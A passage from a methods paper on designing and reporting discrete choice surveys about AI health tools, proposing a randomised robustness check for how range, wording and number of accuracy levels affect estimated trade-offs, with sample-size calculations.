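25-point difference: 625 × 0.634 × 0.366 = 145

50-point difference: 2,500 × 0.750 × 0.250 = 469

If respondents did not adapt to the range, the wider range would reduce the standard error of the weight by 44 percent for the same number of answers. A researcher interested only in precision would therefore prefer it, even if no system on sale fell in its lower half.

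The *DIRECT checklist for reporting discrete choice experiments in health* covers how studies are reported, not how they are designed. Its 26 items range from the decision the study is meant to inform to the precision of the results. For two of them, researchers describe how they derived the attributes and levels and provide the final list. They can do both without explaining why the range of levels suits the decision. Another item covers randomisation, including randomised wording, but a team that gave everyone the same wording can satisfy it by reporting what it did randomise.

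In their Danish hospital survey, Ploug and colleagues published every level and explained why they left out AI that performed worse than a physician. This is good reporting, but it does not show how important performance would have appeared with a wider range.

Complete reporting is still valuable, particularly since most AI studies do not state which effects their design could identify. Because Pearce and colleagues published their weights and levels, others can recalculate the Australian importance scores for different ranges. But testing whether the weights themselves would change requires a second version of the survey.

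ICH goes further than the DIRECT checklist by asking researchers to fix their analysis plan in advance, including how they will use quality checks. If they remove respondents who fail these checks, they should also report the results with everyone included.

### A robustness check for AI surveys

Suppose a clinic must choose between two skin-checking tools. One is 75 percent accurate, and the other is 95 percent accurate but takes seven days longer. The weights from the invented survey are 0.10 per percentage point of accuracy and 0.20 per day of waiting, so 20 points of accuracy are worth 20 × 0.10 / 0.20 = 10 days, and the average patient would prefer the more accurate tool. Researchers could test how the range, wording and number of levels affect these weights in a single experiment.

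To check this, the researchers would assign each respondent at random to a narrow or wide range, to three or five levels, and to one of two wordings ("95 in 100 correct" or "5 in 100 wrong"). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. These are the accuracy levels, in percent:

| | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 75, 85, 95 | 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 |
| Wide range | 55, 75, 95 | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 |

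Everyone sees 75 and 95, so the researchers can compare how much that difference is worth in every version. The waiting times are the same for everyone and run from 1 to 12 days, which is wide enough to include the expected 10. The trade-off rate over the shared span is

*R* = [*V*(95) − *V*(75)] / utility lost per day of waiting

The researchers should estimate a separate utility for each accuracy level. If they fitted a straight line instead, a curve in people's preferences below 75 percent could look like an effect of the range. Using *R* rather than the raw accuracy weight removes any difference in scale between the versions.

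They would then divide *R* in the wide-range half of the sample by *R* in the narrow-range half. If people judge accuracy in absolute terms, the ratio is 1. If they adapt completely to the range, 20 points are worth only five days in the wide version and the ratio is 0.5. The same calculation works for wording and the number of levels. Each comparison uses the whole sample, because the other two features are balanced between the halves.

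Before collecting any data, the researchers need to decide how large a difference would matter. The 2016 FDA guidance recommends finding the estimate that would change the final decision. Here that estimate is seven days, 30 percent below the expected 10, so a ratio of 0.7 would matter. The clinic could have used either version, so the upper limit is 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. If the whole 95 percent interval for the ratio lies between 0.7 and 1.43, the result is robust enough for this decision. If the whole interval lies outside those limits, the design matters. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt similarly set a 5-point limit in advance for their hiring survey.

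The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that with 800 people, the accuracy and waiting weights each have a standard error of about 10 percent of their value, close to the 9 percent for accuracy in the Australian survey. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of the ratio between two halves of 400 has a standard error of about 0.28. These are the intervals the researchers would get if the two versions gave exactly the same trade-off rate:

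| Total respondents | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 800 | 0.57 to 1.74 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 to 1.42 |
| 5,300 | 0.81 to 1.24 |

With 800 people, the result would be inconclusive even if the two halves matched perfectly. With 2,000, the interval would barely fit within the limits, and any chance difference between the halves would push it past one of them. If a design feature had no effect, a sample of 5,300 would give the researchers an 80 percent chance of confirming that its effect was small enough, but only about a 50 percent chance of confirming this for all three features at once.

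A test on this scale is possible, since Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed more than 14,000 people, but most of the AI health surveys in Zhang and colleagues' review were far smaller. Smaller teams could ask each person more questions or look only for large effects. With 800 people, they would have about a 70 percent chance of detecting complete adaptation to the range.

A survey that fails this check can still be useful. Suppose respondents would wait up to 8 extra days for 20 more points of accuracy when the survey describes correct diagnoses, and up to 14 when it describes errors. If the more accurate tool takes 7 days longer, the clinic should choose it because both values exceed the delay. If it takes 12 days longer, the two wordings lead to opposite decisions, and the clinic needs other evidence to choose.
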